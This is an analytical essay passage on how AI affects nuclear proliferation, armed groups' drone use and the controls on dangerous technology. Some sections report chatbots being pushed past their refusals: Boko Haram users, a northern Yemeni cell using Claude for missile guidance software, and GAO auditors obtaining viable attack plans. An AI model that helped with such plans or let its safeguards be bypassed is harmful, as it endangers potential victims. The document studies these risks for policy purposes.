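National intelligence services fill some of the gap with satellites and intercepted communications. Montgomery writes that heat from the building probably revealed Kangson, a covert North Korean enrichment site. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, yet its director general, Rafael Grossi, told his board in November 2026 that the outside of an extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant was complete by the end of October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*. North Korea keeps expanding the plant even though outsiders can follow its growth almost month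 by month. Detection protects other countries only if they can and will act on it.

In Iran, by contrast, inspectors had good access and lost it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% as of 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes that enrichment level as a short technical step from weapons grade. American strikes followed within days. Since then, the IAEA has inspected one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station, in September 2026. In *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-Proliferation* (2026), DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, said that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" at all of Iran's declared facilities, meaning that it no longer has an unbroken record of what is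 where.

Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors still do not know exactly where it is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. JNS reports that Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American military threat remains. Libnanews rightly warns that a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, but an existing stock of enriched uranium is much easier to hide than the plant that made it.

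### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog ask what happens if AI and other technology help states hide a nuclear programme faster than inspectors improve. They put the two sides on a common scale. The enabling index, *P*, measures how far technology helps a state to build a weapon unnoticed. It covers AI, 3D printing, simulation software and similar tools, and it follows an S-curve:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*⁻ᵍᵗ)

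Here *t* is the number of years since 2025 and *g* is a growth rate. The index starts at 20, rises quickly, then flattens as it nears 120. This ceiling represents physical limits, since even perfect designs do not speed up the flow of material through a plant.

The detection index, *D*, starts at 50 and rises in steps, to 55 after three years and 59 after seven. Allison and Herzog chose steps because past improvements mostly came after a shock. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led agencies to combine trade and shipping data.

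The gap between the indices, *G* = *P* − *D*, begins at −30, a comfortable lead for the inspectors. It determines the chance that a secret attempt escapes notice:

*E* = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−0.4*G*))

Allison and Herzog include the 0.9 because they assume there is always a 10% chance that some clue will give a programme away. An attempt's chance of escaping notice changes sharply with the gap between inspectors and hiders. It is about 2% when the inspectors are 10 points ahead, 45% when the two sides are level, and 88% when the hiders are 10 points ahead.

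The model's last input is the rate of attempts, which Allison and Herzog assume is 0.05 a year for the whole world, or one every twenty years. They get this by assuming that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered since 1991. Two of these began before 1991, and the other two, over 34 years, give a rate of 0.06 a year.

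The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, *R*, is the rate of attempts times the chance that an attempt escapes notice, summed over the period. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − *e*⁻ᴿ, so an *R* of 0.40 means a 33% chance.

### Why the numbers come out as they do

Allison and Herzog use three growth rates. "Limited AI" uses the three-year doubling time of technologies such as 3D printing. "Disruptive AI" uses about two years, close to the traditional pace of computer chips. "Transformative AI" uses seven months, a pace taken from the most advanced AI. They run each rate with the ordinary detection steps and again with a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises *D* to 62 after one year, 72 after three and 82 after six, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

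Simple arithmetic reproduces the results. Because the escape formula switches abruptly, almost no attempts escape detection before *P* overtakes *D*, and about 90% do afterwards. The expected number of undetected attempts is then 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for each year left in the ten-year period after that.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate *g*, per year | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
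| Ordinary detection: year in which *P* overtakes *D* | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.045 × years remaining | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Published *R* | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Large investment: year in which *P* overtakes *D* | 10.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.045 × years remaining | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Published *R* | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Published *R* if opportunity tempts states, ordinary detection | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
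| Published *R* if opportunity tempts states, large investment | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The investment gains four years in the slow case, almost three in the middle case and four months in the fast one. Even with all three improvements in place on the first day, the fast curve would pass them after two years, and *R* would fall only from 0.40 to 0.36. Allison and Herzog therefore conclude that better detectors cannot contain the fastest case, and that governments would have to slow the spread of the technology or give states less reason to want a bomb.

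In the slow case, investment in detection cuts the risk to zero largely because the model covers only ten years. Concealment overtakes the improved detectors at about year 10.3. Over fifteen years, the same investment would leave an expected 0.2 undetected attempts, more than the 0.17 that ordinary detection leaves over ten. The model caps concealment at 120, well above the best detection level of 82. These assumed limits mean that concealment always overtakes detection eventually, and the pace of progress only determines when.

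### When opportunity tempts states

The last two rows of the table, unlike the others, assume that governments consider their chances of being caught. Allison and Herzog draw on Narang's account of how states pursue a bomb. Some hedge by building up civilian capability that stops short of a weapon, some hide their weapons programs, and some sprint openly for a bomb. A state that expects inspectors to catch it has good reason to hedge. If the inspectors fall behind, hiding becomes more attractive.

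The model therefore lets the rate of attempts rise with the gap, to a maximum of four times its normal level:

λ = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + exp(−0.1(*G* − 40)))]

In the slow case, the gap stays around 20 points or less and the published risk hardly changes. In the middle case, the gap reaches 40 points in the tenth year. In the fast case, it passes 40 points in the third year and *R* rises to 1.44, which corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

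Large investment then becomes worthwhile again in the fast case, lowering *R* to 0.90, though it still catches hardly any more of the attempts that states make. With detection at 82 and the ceiling at 120, the gap cannot exceed 38 points after year six, so fewer governments are tempted to try. On these assumptions, better detection in the fast case would be valuable mainly as a deterrent.

### Weak points in the model

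Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. They chose the starting levels, the ceiling and the size of each step because they seemed plausible, not from measurements. They test other values, but the ceilings they try range only from 100 to 140, all above the best detection level. If physical limits on material held the enabling index to 80, the improved detectors would fall behind only in the fast case, from about year two to year six, and then stay ahead for good. By choosing only higher ceilings, they assume an answer to the central question about nuclear weapons, which is whether AI can overcome the material bottleneck.

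The "Limited AI" case also assumes faster progress than its name suggests, since the enabling index quadruples in ten years, from 20 to 80. If progress nearly stopped, detection could hold for much longer than 6.3 years.

Allison and Herzog's published paper contains some errors. One equation has the wrong sign, so detection improves as the hiders pull ahead. A later equation corrects this, and the published results fit the later one. The opportunism figures do not quite follow from the stated formula, which gives about 0.42 and 1.34, while the table has 0.36 and 1.44. A response a little over twice as steep would come close to both table values. Allison and Herzog also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. Under their equations, the risk falls by at most about 6%, because the chance of escaping notice falls only from 90%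 to 85%. None of these errors changes the ranking of the scenarios, but the last one weakens their advice that raising this minimum is among the most effective things governments can do.

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that the length of task AI can complete now doubles roughly every four months. Using that figure in the model moves the overtaking date from 1.1 years to 0.6, so the first improved detectors, due after a year, would arrive too late. But *R* rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, since it cannot exceed 0.45 without opportunism. A more basic doubt is whether the length of a software task has much to do with how hard it is to run a secret enrichment plant.

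The model tests each attempt only once, when it begins, which exaggerates the danger because a real programme takes years and gives inspectors many chances to find it. The model understates the danger by assuming that *D* never falls. In Iran, inspectors lost most of their knowledge within weeks because of a war. The estimated rate of attempts is also based partly on detected programmes, so it leaves out any that went undetected.

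The model covers only states. A terrorist group without an enrichment plant would have no enrichment to conceal, and its chances of obtaining a weapon would depend on how well states guard their nuclear material.

### Montgomery's objection

Montgomery doubts that new technology changes much. He divides its spread into four stages, each of which can go wrong. A state first has to get access to a technology, but instructions leave out tacit knowledge. It then has to put the technology to use, and may lack the engineers or suppliers to do so. Next it has to fit the technology into its existing programme, and a large programme is hard to reorganise around a new method. Finally, it faces other states' responses, and rivals may tighten export controls or resort to sabotage.

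Montgomery's main example is the Khan network, which he concludes slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even though it supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had taken the centrifuge plans from a European company, but they were incomplete, inaccurate and for a design the company had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines of their own. Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, American and British intelligence learned what to look for. By 2003 they could follow a shipment bound for Libya from the factory that made it.

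That conclusion fits Libya, which never came close to a bomb. It fits Iran less well, because Iran struggled with the same centrifuge design and still accumulated the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium that inspectors can no longer find. North Korea chose a better design and was probably making its own parts by 2009. The network did not speed up North Korea's first test in 2006, which used plutonium, but enrichment has since enlarged the country's arsenal. A delay of ten or twenty years is valuable, but it does not rule out an eventual bomb.

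Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike a centrifuge, is a general commercial product, so most states already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone operations. AI may also pass on tacit knowledge that a stolen blueprint leaves out. The reply is convincing for calculation, design and planning. It is weaker for factory work, because being good with AI tools does not make someone good at running centrifuges. The trial in which AI barely helped novices finish laboratory work concerned biology, but it is a reason for caution here too.

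The two views mostly disagree about time. Montgomery expects each new danger to provoke a response that restores the balance. The Allison and Herzog model leaves out this feedback, because its detection steps come on fixed dates however large the threat grows. History supports Montgomery's view that a response comes, but the response to Iraq took six years. A six-year response would arrive barely in time in the slow case, where detection fails after 6.3 years, and about five years too late in the fast case.

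### AI and 3D printing on both sides

3D printing (additive manufacturing) is the technology most likely to turn AI's designs into parts. Allison and Herzog expect the combination of AI and 3D printing to make a nuclear programme less visible and to help states avoid buying components that draw attention. CISS's *Why Nuclear Export Controls Must Keep Pace with Emerging Technologies* adds that export rules written for physical goods work poorly for knowledge that crosses borders as data.

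Montgomery answers that printed parts still need skilled finishing, that printers are slow and have trouble with large components, and that orders for the special metal powders would give warning, as orders for metal tubes did in the past. Printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as conventional ones. He thinks the more likely result is that states with nuclear weapons will use printing to improve them. His view of 3D printing relies partly on assessments from 2017 and earlier, when the machines were less capable, but the point about heat does not depend on how capable the printers are.

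Inspectors can also use AI. Allison and Herzog describe software that helps tell earthquakes from nuclear tests, programs that search trade records for suspicious purchases, and the IAEA's work on digital twins, which are computer copies of a facility that analysts can compare with readings from the real one. Results so far are mixed. Montgomery cites one attempt in which software that searched news articles failed to spot proliferation risks that experts already knew about.

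The task is harder because real cases are rare. If a program examined 1,400 facilities and wrongly flagged only 1% of them, inspectors would have 14 false alarms to investigate in every round, while the Allison and Herzog model predicts one real case in twenty years. AI would save inspectors much time in sorting images and records, but someone would still have to visit the sites, and a government can refuse access.

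Slow institutions may be a bigger obstacle to detection than weak software. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticizes states preparing the treaty's 2026 review for again sidelining AI monitoring and antineutrino detectors, which could pick up particles that reactors emit. Aparo, the head of the IAEA's inspection department, was more optimistic at the agency's November 2026 symposium, citing new equipment and closer work with industry on plants that are easier to inspect. If inspectors could adopt AI as quickly as companies do, *D* would rise along its own curve, and the model's most pessimistic results would no longer follow.

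Experts disagree about how much AI helps people obtain nuclear weapons. European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) argues that AI lets people without the necessary knowledge acquire the ability to produce fissile material, but this conflates knowing how to make the material with having a plant that makes it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* replies that AI is only one of several things that help, along with a larger supply of physics graduates. A review for NTI by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) lists proliferation and nuclear terrorism among the risks of commercial innovation, and nonproliferation among its opportunities. Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026) looks five to ten years ahead and stresses how heavily such weapons have relied on human expertise.

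### Who gains from a faster pace

Rapid progress in software alone would most help states that already have uranium, plants and engineers. They could plan better, make fewer mistakes and perhaps finish sooner. For a country with none of these, or for a terrorist group, getting the nuclear material would remain the obstacle. The spread of nuclear weapons therefore probably depends less on AI advice than the spread of other weapons of mass destruction does.

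Rapid progress in robotics would matter more. If machines could build and run a plant, a hidden programme would need fewer staff, leaving fewer people who might reveal it, as in an automated laboratory. The plant would still need uranium, electricity and specialised equipment. It would also still give off heat, so it would not be much easier to hide from satellites.

The main concern with terrorists is the security of nuclear material that states already hold, because a war or a collapsing government could put it within their reach at any level of AI. Herzog has proposed a six-month trial in which the United States and China would test whether AI can better protect civilian nuclear sites against theft, sabotage and terrorism, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*. The proposal suits slow and rapid AI progress equally well, since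 guarding existing material does not require predicting how capable AI will become.

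## Armed groups and cheap autonomous drones

Governments can guard nuclear material, but nobody can guard the parts of a small drone in the same way, because shops sell them to hobbyists, farmers and film crews. Armed groups can also get advice from the same chatbots as everyone else. The best evidence on how they use that advice comes from interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a report by Anthropic on people who misused its models, and a test by American government auditors.

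### What former Boko Haram members described

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria that has split into two rival factions. Most of what outsiders know about its use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026.

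HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Both factions had set up units to query AI systems for commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 people. The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, plan raids and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. The chatbots refused some requests, but trained users often got round the refusals. One man said his faction had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 fighters were sometimes enough.

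Researchers who relied on online traces had seen much less. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a network of researchers on extremism and technology, still described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and gave video editing as an example. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, the factions had started using AI in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Outsiders therefore took about two years to find out how the insurgents were using it.

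Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks they could not have carried out otherwise. Commanders who have just lost 60 of 200 fighters might well try smaller raids without a chatbot's advice. The former members' faith in AI is another reason for caution. One told her, "We believe it knows everything", and someone who believes that is unlikely to notice wrong answers.

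ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved with the groups in 2024. Their accounts of training in 2025 are therefore presumably second-hand, and the models they used were much weaker than those of 2026. Juelich did not test whether the newest safeguards would stop such users, but this matters less because the best open-weight models now outperform the closed models of mid-2024. A group that can rent or buy suitable computers could run one of these models and get better advice than Boko Haram had, without any company being able to refuse.

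Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that the interviews fit his own research. He expects AI to make groups better at what they already do and thinks it is less likely to produce new types of attack. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the factions' use of AI has stayed conventional.

### Missile software in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company's investigators could read what users had typed, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In one case, people used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles.

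Press reports often attribute the attempt to develop missiles with Claude to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen, as in the headline of Raj (2026), *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket*. Anthropic described the users as "a cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* (2026). El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, points out that the company did not identify the users, and that the link to the Houthis is inferred from who holds the territory. The inference is reasonable, but a member of the Houthis' political bureau called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons.

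The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Raj reports that it ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, as in a small engineering team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The cell then fired a guided rocket. The launch apparently failed, since within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had its own simulation software, which runs offline.

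Nobody outside the cell knows how far it would have got without Claude. The case is also weak evidence of how common such work is, since Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can only report those it detected. If the cell did belong to the Houthis, it had territory, money and a foreign sponsor, so it is a poor guide to what a lone attacker could do.

In the same report's chapter on hacking, criminals who used Claude took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, and in another theft AI agents did nearly all of the work. The missile builders had similar help, but they also needed a working rocket, which even perfect guidance software can't replace, and their launch failed.

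### What auditors got out of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable" after research, site visits and talks with experts.

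The GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which output. Press accounts differ on whether both plans to attack the grid used drones. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that both did, while Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports a drone in one and firearms in the other.

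The GAO's test shows that a persistent, capable person could get past the safeguards of the time, but not that the chatbots gave that person an advantage. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI had done better than an ordinary internet search, and the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope. Cybernews writes that the chatbots did in hours what normally takes weeks or months, but the GAO did not measure that. The investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, so a novice might have done worse. Some answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

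Four attempts are also very few. Chatbots that complied only half the time would still comply all four times in about 6% of such tests. OpenAI later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and reported more refusals, though nobody outside the company has checked this. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

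The GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for you. The same limit applies in all three accounts, and drones remove part of it because they can carry out some physical tasks.

### Why drones spread faster than weapons of mass destruction

A group that wants an armed drone can start with a finished product, unlike a would-be maker of a biological or nuclear weapon. It already has an airframe, motors, a camera and flight software, and civilian buyers pay for improvements. The group has to add a weapon and learn to fly the drone, and most insurgents already have explosives.

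Armed groups can also learn to use drones much faster than they can learn laboratory work. A pilot sees at once whether the drone reached its target, and a crash destroys one drone. The tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked matters far less when every attempt produces a clear result within minutes.

Armed groups also have more use for drones than for biological weapons, since an insurgency can use drones every week to watch or attack an army base, while few groups have a use for a disease that might kill their own supporters. Small drones are also hard to control, because restricting them as tightly as enriched uranium would hurt many lawful users.

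Drones are also the main exception to robotics lagging behind software, because their hardware is already good enough. Better software could therefore quickly make them more effective weapons, even before anyone builds the general-purpose robots that a secret laboratory or an automated police force would need.

### Which parts of an attack autonomy replaces

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Ukraine had tens of thousands of drones on its front lines, but that people steered most of them by remote control. He described an autonomous weapon as one that makes its own decisions about whom to kill. There are partial steps between remote control and full autonomy, much as cars gained automatic braking and lane-keeping before they could drive themselves.

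| Part of the attack | Why it limits attackers today | What autonomy changes | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Each drone needs a trained person for the whole flight | One person can send many drones at once | Choosing the target, preparing and launching the drones |
| Radio link | Defenders can jam the signal or use it to find the pilot | The drone can carry on without a signal | Getting within range unnoticed |
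| Target recognition | A person has to see and identify the target | Software compares what the camera sees with what it has learned | Deciding what counts as a target, and bearing the mistakes |
| Coordination | Pilots get in each other's way and react slowly | Drones share information and divide up the work | Setting the overall aim |

In the near term, the limits that matter most to an armed group are its need for drone pilots and a radio link. Trained pilots are scarce and an army can kill or arrest them, and jamming the radio link is one of the cheapest defences an army has. A drone that can finish its flight on its own weakens both limits, even if it has no other autonomous abilities.

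Target recognition is harder, but how accurate it must be depends on the attacker. An army that obeys the laws of war needs software that can tell enemy fighters from civilians and surrendering soldiers, while a group that wants to kill anyone in a crowd does not. The least scrupulous users can therefore adopt autonomous weapons first, with software that a responsible army would reject.

Coordination between drones is the most distant step. Scharre thinks drones that cooperate and adapt to events would change warfare far more than the same number of drones searching for targets alone, but he expects such coordination to take decades.

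### What groups have done so far, and what states do better

*Digital Shadows*, an article on terrorist groups in Nigeria and the Sahel, reports that Islamic State's West Africa Province, the Boko Haram faction aligned with Islamic State, tried to attack a military base in Borno in April with four drones carrying grenades. The group had used drones for surveillance before, but never for a direct attack.

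The Houthis are at the other end of the range. Mint's *Anthropic finds Claude AI-assisted missile development activity in Yemen* reports that in September 2026 they were still attacking Red Sea shipping with missiles and drones, which added to the pressure on oil markets. Much of the harm is economic, because a few successful hits can make ships reroute and raise prices far away. The two cases aren't enough to estimate cost per attack or deaths per drone, but they suggest that a group's territory and sponsors explain more of its reach than its access to AI does.

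The gap between four drones and tens of thousands fairly reflects the advantages states still have. They can replace losses from factories, train pilots by the thousand and find targets by satellite. They also have automated defences. Scharre notes that warships have been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically since at least the 1980s, although American Patriot batteries also hit friendly forces in 2003. Such systems are too expensive to put around every market, stadium and power station, so a state's battlefield advantage doesn't extend to protecting its cities.

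States may also lose their lead in software through theft. According to Anthropic, hackers whom it links to Russian intelligence used Claude in a campaign against Ukrainian and European targets, and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The thieves were probably working for a state, but a drone's recognition software is a file, like a trained model, and its owner can't recall a stolen copy.

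### Should a large swarm count as a weapon of mass destruction?

The usual definition of WMD covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, but a United Nations commission agreed in 1948 to also include future weapons of comparable destructive effect. American criminal law is much broader and counts ordinary bombs and grenades, so a single armed drone would qualify. The dispute over whether drones are WMD concerns the international definition, which is tied to treaties, inspections and stigma.

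Those who classify swarms of armed autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction argue that autonomy lets an attacker kill more people without needing more soldiers. Armies could always kill thousands with rifles, but they needed thousands of soldiers, some of whom might refuse. With enough autonomous drones, a handful of people could do it. The software may also be unable to tell civilians from soldiers, which is one of the main objections to poison gas. And a swarm leaves no fallout or infection, so an attacker has fewer reasons to hold back.

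Opponents of classifying drone swarms as WMD reply that each drone kills few people, so the harm grows only in proportion to the number launched. Shooting down half of a swarm saves roughly half of its victims, whereas a virus spreads by itself and a nuclear weapon needs to get through only once. The label could also weaken the stigma that protects people from chemical and biological weapons. Every large army will own many drones, so either most states would become holders of WMD or governments would stop taking the term seriously.

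Suppose that one drone in ten gets through and kills one person. A thousand drones would then kill about 100 people, and killing 100,000 would take a million drones. On these assumptions, a swarm would kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon or a severe epidemic. But about 150 drones would kill as many people as the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen. Anyone who excludes swarms from weapons of mass destruction because they kill too few people has to explain why a small chemical attack counts.

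The better argument against the label is that controls on drones would be hard to verify. Controls on nuclear and chemical weapons work on materials that inspectors can weigh and count. A thousand camera drones differ from a thousand-drone weapon mostly in software and payload, which an inspector could not see from outside and an owner could change overnight. Limits on particular features, such as software that selects human targets without a person's approval, avoid the argument over numbers but are just as hard to verify.

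Terrorist use of drone swarms remains some way off. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes it as a subject of wide speculation, and four drones with grenades are not a swarm in Scharre's sense.

### Gradual improvement or a first great attack

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July by the Washington think tank CSIS, Subrahmanian (2026) argues that AI will not transform terrorism overnight. He thinks it is more likely to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, and that it will also strengthen counterterrorism, at some risk to privacy. Juelich's interviews partly support this view, since the factions mostly got better at things they already did. But the interviews also suggest that he underrates weapons and tactics, which mattered to the factions at least as much as propaganda.

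The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, gives the most developed version of the worried view. Juelich co-wrote it, so it is not independent of her interviews. It starts from an imagined disaster and examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine testable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

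Subrahmanian describes the usual case and the Belfer Center the worst case, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. AI could leave most terrorism largely unchanged and still make one terrible attack possible. The nine predictions concern how such an attack would happen, so several years without one would not refute them. They also leave out drones, where armed groups have made the most progress.

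Evidence could narrow the disagreement. The easiest step would be the comparison the GAO left out, in which some people plan a simulated attack using chatbots and others use only the internet. Researchers could also compare armed groups that have AI units with similar groups that don't, and check whether the first set's attacks became deadlier by a larger margin after 2023. Seized laptops and court cases would show whether AI supplied something the attackers lacked or only saved them time. If a small group without a state sponsor used drones that kept flying despite jamming and found their own targets, the sceptical view would be hard to defend. Five more years in which such groups mostly improved their raids and videos would strongly support it.

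### Copying on the slow path, surprise on the rapid one

If progress is slow, armed groups copy technology that armies and civilian companies have already tested, and defenders have usually encountered it by then. ADF Magazine describes how soldiers in Nigeria dug trenches around their bases to stop attackers on motorcycles, and the attackers asked AI how to get across. Each side had time to see what the other had done. Armed groups would still become more dangerous over the years, because drones get cheaper and more people learn to use them.

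The pace of progress in drone software determines whether defenders can keep up. Suppose that each new generation reaches armed groups six months after it appears, and that governments need two years to buy and install a defence. Attackers then have an 18-month head start. If a new generation appears every three years, targets are exposed half of the time. If one appears every year, attackers get the next generation before the defence against the last one is in place, so targets are always exposed. Cutting the two years to nine months would reduce the exposure to three months in every twelve. These delays are invented, and the calculation assumes that each generation defeats the older defences, but it illustrates how governments can gain more by buying defences faster than by buying better ones.

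Hacking provides an early example of rapid adaptation. The Russia-linked hackers in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products could detect their tools and rebuild any that were caught. Defenders now gain much less time from each new detection than they used to. Drone hardware can't change that fast while people have to build and test it, but drone software can, and capable robots in factories would shorten the time needed for hardware changes.

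States would benefit from rapid progress first, and they could use it to build cheap automatic defences as well as drone swarms. The dangerous period runs from the first capable drones to the first affordable protection for ordinary places. Its length depends partly on governments with advanced drones, because an armed group that could never develop such weapons may receive them from a sponsor or capture them in a war.

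## Which controls can keep up

Defenders against drones fall behind when they take two years to buy a defence and attackers take six months to copy new software. Governments trying to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands have the same difficulty. They usually take years to change rules, and often do so only after a crisis, while AI changes within months. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) calls this the pacing problem and gives four reasons for it. Companies know more about a new technology than the officials who regulate it. They also pay better, so they attract many of the experts governments need. Industries lobby to keep arrangements that suit them. Finally, rules work best before a technology is widespread and expensive to change, but its effects are hard to foresee at that stage.

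Clarke and Whittlestone expect faster science to make this worse. Officials would have less time to learn about each new capability and would have to start writing rules for it while the danger was still hypothetical.

A crisis often ends the delay. Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to stricter inspections, though only after six years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American checks on made-to-order DNA as a "progression of reactive steps" that began after scientists built poliovirus chemically in 2002. Waiting for a crisis is tolerable if the first one is small, like a raid with four drones, but it is a poor plan for epidemics because the first one could be the disaster the rule should have prevented.

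A control can stay effective despite fast progress if its operators can update it as quickly as the technology changes, or if it acts on something that AI barely changes. Nuclear inspection still works after half a century largely because a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. The six controls below differ considerably in both respects. The times and the last column are rough judgements.

| Control | Acts on | Run by | State in November 2026 | Time to change | Weakened more by |
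|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Requests to closed models | AI companies | Mostly voluntary in the United States | Days to weeks | Slow progress |
| Weight security | Files of trained parameters | AI companies, with some government help | Mostly company policy | Weeks for basic measures, years for strong ones | Rapid progress |
| Rules on open release | The decision to publish a model | Governments, if they adopt such rules | No American licence requirement, no international ban | Years | Rapid progress |
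| Chip export controls | Advanced AI chips | Governments, chiefly the American one | In force | Months for a rule, years for its full effect | Slow progress |
| DNA synthesis screening | Orders for custom DNA and RNA | Suppliers, under government rules | New American policy, in full force from October 2027 | Years | Rapid progress |
| Equipment controls | Laboratory and factory machines, and investment in their makers | Governments | Some in force, a new American investment rule proposed | A year or more | Rapid progress in robotics |

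### Controls on the models themselves

Access limits adapt fastest, because the company that runs a closed model can change its filters and customer checks whenever it likes. It is less clear how well these limits work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that some AI systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past their safeguards. A year later, US government auditors tested four chatbots and got usable help with attack plans from all of them. Both results can be true, because companies guard some subjects, such as biological weapons, more heavily than others.

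Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies verify their customers' identities. A virologist with a real need could then get answers that a new anonymous account could not. Someone who lost an account for trying to bypass the safeguards would have to pass the identity check again. They also want governments to test the safeguards, because much of the knowledge about weapons is classified.

One proposal is to use legal liability instead of licensing. The law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its AI to cause a catastrophe. The argument against licensing is that the best safeguards change every year and few agencies have the expertise to identify them, so a licence would soon require the wrong ones (the pacing problem). A liability rule can stay the same while companies change their methods. But a court would have to decide how much an AI model contributed to an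 attack, which is hard to establish even in the best-documented cases so far.

Limiting access to closed models helps only with capabilities that open-weight models lack. If progress stalls, open-weight developers catch up and the limits protect very little. Rapid progress gives companies a larger lead to protect, but less time to test each model before the next one.

Weight security protects that lead against theft of the trained parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection that would stop both well-funded terrorists and employees who would publish a model out of conviction. Companies can quickly limit how many people can access the weights. Governments could share intelligence about hackers, require companies to hire testers who try to break in, and change the laws that restrict background checks.

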